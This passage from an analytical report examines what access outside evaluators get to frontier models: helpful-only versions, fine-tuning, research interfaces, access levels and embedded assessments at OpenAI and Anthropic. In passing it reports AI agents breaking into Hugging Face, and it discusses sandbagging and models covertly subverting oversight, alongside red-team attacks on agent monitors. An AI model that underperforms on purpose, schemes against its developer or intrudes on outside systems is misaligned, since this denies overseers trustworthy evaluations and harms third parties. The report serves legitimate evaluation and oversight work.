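How useful a helpful-only model is depends on why the public model scores too low. With a helpful-only model and good tools, an evaluator might have found much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology by prompting. A helpful-only model is probably little use against sandbagging, judging by Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. The raw chain of thought may help a little with sandbagging. In their January 2026 paper on access, Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can use it to distinguish a refusal or an apparent underperformance from a real limit.

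The evaluator also has to trust that the helpful-only model is otherwise as good as the public one. Removing refusals by supervised training made Llama models noticeably worse at harmless trivia, and a rushed developer could do similar damage. The evaluator can check by running both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the public model completes 70% of ordinary programming tasks and the helpful-only version completes 55%, a low hacking score from the helpful-only version is poor evidence about the public model's hacking ability.

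Time is often short as well. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests whether models scheme against their developers, and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Even if Anthropic had offered fine-tuning, a week would hardly have been enough to write expert examples, train several versions and read the transcripts. An evaluator who hopes to train a model before its release should already have the data ready and have tried it on an older model.

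This kind of access comes with conditions on publication. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tends to go to well-known organisations with existing relationships. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to its evaluations of six sets of models between April 2025 and September 2026. METR did five of these in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The sixth covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without their developers' involvement.

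### An exemption from screening

For an evaluator with 300 hacking tasks and a trainable model, an exemption would be the most direct remedy. It would have to cover both the check on the training file and the safety check on the trained model, because a model trained on an approved file could still fail the second check. It would not change anything else about the service, including the choice of models. On OpenAI's own service, it would be useful for only a few more weeks.

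The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations, recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can. This is a sensible minimum because it lets evaluators study what a paying customer could do. But it doesn't cover models that nobody outside the company can fine-tune, and evaluators studying the risks of stolen weights need access to those models.

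Developers worry that someone could take over or misuse an exempt account. The precautions Charnock and colleagues collect from other industries would fit this case well. They include accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what the job requires, and a log of everything the account did. The developer could also insist on deleting the trained model on an agreed date, although the evaluator would want to save the model's outputs first.

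This request compromises the independence of the result less than the other four do, because the evaluator still chooses the examples, runs the sweep and scores the answers. The developer learns a lot about the test, but it would learn that from any fine-tuning job on its servers.

### An interface built for research

Researchers proposed a better arrangement, called "structured access", years ago. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets outsiders carry out specific operations through an interface, reserving more sensitive operations for people it trusts more. Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated which operations researchers need in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*.

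One classification divides access to a model into five categories: sampling from it, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and getting supporting material such as training data or related models of different sizes. It further divides fine-tuning into supervised training, training with a custom loss, and reinforcement learning. Commercial services have offered supervised training and a restricted form of reinforcement learning.

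Bucknall and Trager then examined 66 safety papers published since 2020. Nearly three-quarters of the papers on alignment (making models behave as intended) involved fine-tuning. None of those papers relied on a provider's interface alone for model access. The researchers used either open models they had downloaded or models their own organisation had built. Evaluation papers used commercial interfaces much more, because most needed only a model's answers. The sample started from the publications of five AI organisations, so it probably overstates how many researchers have internal access. It also dates from April 2023, before OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5.

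In the study's 12 interviews, seven researchers, all mainly academics, said that access decided which projects they pursued. One studied how models behave after fine-tuning and would have had to drop a project if there had been no practical way to fine-tune them. Open models weren't a good substitute, because training the largest ones was too expensive and complicated.

Eight interviewees complained about missing information, and several wanted to know which algorithm a commercial service used to fine-tune models. Researchers were less concerned about evaluations because they thought there was still plenty to learn from prompting alone, although some considered fine-tuning important because certain abilities appear only after it. The interviews took place when models were much weaker, and the interviewees expected that evaluators would need deeper access as models improved.

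Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" that offers at least supervised fine-tuning, with more flexible training for trusted researchers who can show they need it. Developers would explain the training algorithm, which Bucknall and Trager considered fairly safe to disclose because it reveals little about the original model. They would also keep old versions available after releasing new ones and offer related models of different sizes. These features would have solved several problems evaluators met in 2026, such as unrepeatable results and difficulty transferring gains between models. But the recommendations don't include an exemption from data screening, so an evaluator would have to negotiate that separately.

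The most valuable addition for a capability evaluator would be a custom loss. Anyone who can sample answers, score them and supply a loss can do reinforcement learning without a separate service for it. The evaluator could run the grader and live tools on their own machines and send the developer only the answers and scores. They could also train on a few demonstrations before switching to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's customers couldn't do in 2026. Thinking Machines' Tinker already works roughly this way for open models, so the approach is technically possible, but a developer might not allow it for a model whose design is secret.

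### Three access levels

In the January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues turned their categories of access into three levels, partly so that evaluators and developers could state briefly what access they had agreed on. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | Unfiltered fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Fine-tuning with a custom loss |
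| Other access to the model | Helpful-only version, checkpoints, chain of thought, safety filters switched off | Probabilities of output tokens, choice of sampling method | Activations and gradients |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Even larger jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

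The lowest level therefore includes a helpful-only model, while fine-tuning starts at the second. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted less than a week, which is shorter than even the lowest level requires. None of the levels mentions reinforcement learning, so an evaluator who wants it should ask for it explicitly, or check that a promised custom loss comes with enough sampling to implement reinforcement learning.

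The paper argues that Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for leading developers and unlikely to create significant security risks. It says Level 2 is already the state of the art, and cites as evidence that OpenAI has previously provided supervised fine-tuning on custom data. If that refers to the commercial service, the precedent is weak, because that fine-tuning was always filtered. The paper found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model.

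### Training by the developer's own staff

Alternatively, the evaluator can write a specification and have the developer's staff carry out the training. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a developer can bring its own reinforcement learning methods, a large computing budget and people who know the model. An outside evaluator working alone would rarely match any of these. The developer can also train a model that it hasn't released, and it doesn't have to share the weights or training code with the evaluator.

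The disadvantage is that the developer usually hopes for a low score, which can affect the result even if nobody cheats. Staff who are busy with a launch may stop after three runs when twelve would have found a better model, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the final score alone.

A good specification would reduce this problem. Before anyone sees a result, it should fix the examples or environments, the minimum number of runs, the computing budget and the rule for choosing the best version. The evaluator should keep the final test away from the people doing the training, then run it on the finished model. The evaluator can also put a harmless made-up habit in the training data, as in a commercial run, to check that the training had some effect.

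The evaluator also needs evidence of what the staff did. Charnock and colleagues describe three degrees of disclosure for a developer's internal tests. At the lowest, the developer only makes assertions about its results. For example, OpenAI attested to METR in 2025 that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. The next degree adds a description of the methods and the uncertainty. At the highest, the developer hands over complete reports and transcripts. Only this degree would let the evaluator check whether the staff followed its training specification.

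This arrangement may be easier to obtain than others because it fits how developers think about outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. On this view, the developer makes the first measurement and the outsider checks it. An evaluator who wants an independent measurement would give up a lot by accepting this role, though checking a thorough measurement may still be more useful than making a poor one.

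### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work in the developer's offices with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and mentions training environments among the systems they could use. Employees studying a model's maximum capabilities can normally train it, so the same access would remove nearly every limit of a commercial service.

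The assessments so far have had other purposes. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't even send prompts to the model involved. Neither assessment required fine-tuning.

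Both companies then promised more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed in September, promising "employee-like access". It is unclear whether Anthropic's arrangement will let evaluators train models.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

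| Assessor | What it will examine | Access described in November | Fine-tuning by the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some staff | Not mentioned |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, records of training and tests | Not mentioned, though METR can run "elicitation experiments" |
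| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, transcripts, safety documents | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Not mentioned |

METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to what a capability evaluator needs. In a post quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI promises that METR can set its own priorities and repeat its experiments within the agreed limits. The "elicitation experiments" could in principle include training, but OpenAI describes the access as permission to sample from checkpoints, which suggests prompting. METR will also be looking for misbehaviour, and testing whether a model deceives people requires different training from testing how well it can hack.

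OpenAI said that the programme's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so none of the four organisations is assigned to find out how dangerous a model becomes when someone trains it to be dangerous. The access could still help answer that question indirectly. Apollo Research will study whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, and evidence that it did would make sandbagging a more realistic concern.

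The terms also limit what outsiders will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have six weeks of access from early December, and that this access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and can request redactions of confidential material. Transluce can't publish any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, so a capability evaluator that fine-tuned such a model under the same terms couldn't publish its score. However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

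Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a larger project, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain its conditions and limitations.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Many safety researchers said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

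Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo, citing technical difficulty, security or trade secrets. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the assessors' own announcements support many of its points about access. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired similarly argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. The researchers have a grievance, but they also know the company from the inside.

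OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that a process exists for officially confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

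That reply is partly fair. Six weeks of limited access is more than most evaluators have had, and Transluce and OpenAI already intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the access fell short of Altman's promise, because "employee-like" was itself a fairly clear standard. METR had also spelled out what it would mean. Mother Jones reports that METR wrote in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code.

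For capability evaluation, access to training code matters more than access to Slack. An evaluator with the code, some computing time and permission to use them could do their own fine-tuning, and conversations with staff would mainly speed up the work. The public argument in November was mostly about conversations and documents, so evaluators who want training access will have to press for it themselves in the next round.

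### Why developers hesitate

Developers' objections to deeper access concern misuse, trade secrets and cost, and they don't apply equally to every kind of training.

The main objection to unfiltered fine-tuning is the risk of misuse. An evaluator who trains a model on real attacks will end up with one that helps carry them out, and a dishonest employee or someone with a leaked copy could use it. The usual safeguards are vetting, contracts, logs and keeping the model on the developer's servers. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises reduces the risk further, because the developer can supply the computers and control what leaves the building.

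Trade secrets are a bigger problem for the more technical kinds of access. Outsiders can work out details such as a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to its output tokens. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations could approximately reconstruct its weights. Supervised fine-tuning reveals far less, and developers evidently didn't regard it as a serious leak, since they sold it to thousands of organisations for years.

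Some technical proposals would let evaluators run computations without seeing the sensitive numbers. OpenMined, a non-profit, has suggested giving evaluators a mock version of the system and its data, where they can write and debug code that the developer then runs on the real model. An evaluator could write a complete training program this way, but debugging would be slow because a program that works on the mock version may fail on the real one, and training usually takes several attempts. Researchers interviewed by Bucknall and Trager disagreed about how much such methods can hide. One thought outsiders could test some of a model's internal structure without seeing the actual values, while another thought any useful experiment would reveal a good deal about the design.

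Secure enclaves also have practical limits. In January, Charnock and colleagues noted that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that tools of this kind need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. The second limit applies to fine-tuning a leading model, which is computation on that scale.

Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. In the September paper, Charnock and colleagues propose supervision and cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator couldn't move to a competitor. These measures protect the developer, but few people can do this work, and a long ban might discourage them from taking it.

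The objection that outside access takes too much work is reasonable but easy to overstate. Someone has to negotiate the contract, set up accounts and answer questions, often just before a launch. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce this work, and the second evaluator should take less of it than the first. Exempting an evaluator from screening requires hardly any engineering, while a research interface for a closed model requires a lot. This difference may be why evaluators have had more success asking for helpful-only models.

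### What the law requires

So far, evaluators have obtained most of this access by asking for it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives them some support. Developers can sign the Code as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, and those that do must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. They must also give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify which kinds.

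Charnock and colleagues tried to fill the gap by matching their levels to three standards in the Code. They equate Level 1 with "best practice", which they treat as the minimum, Level 2 with "the state of the art" and Level 3 with "more innovative" methods. On this reading, a European evaluator has a good argument for getting access to a helpful-only model. The Code says evaluators who monitor a model after its release should get the versions with the fewest safety measures, and Charnock and colleagues reason that the same should apply before release. The Code also treats 20 working days as appropriate for most tests.

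The argument for fine-tuning is weaker. Under the Code, developers should guard against under-elicitation and sandbagging, and have outsiders test whether safeguards hold up against determined attackers. Both are hard to do without training the model. But the paper concludes only that evaluators "may need" to fine-tune to test safeguards, and that developers may offer a custom loss to address under-elicitation and sandbagging. The paper also acknowledges that the Code is open to interpretation, and a developer's lawyers would presumably interpret it more narrowly.

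In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, according to the September paper by Charnock and colleagues. Neither provision, as the paper describes it, mentions access for training. A developer could describe an approach in which outsiders only send prompts, and an auditor could confirm that it did so, without anyone outside the company having fine-tuned a model.
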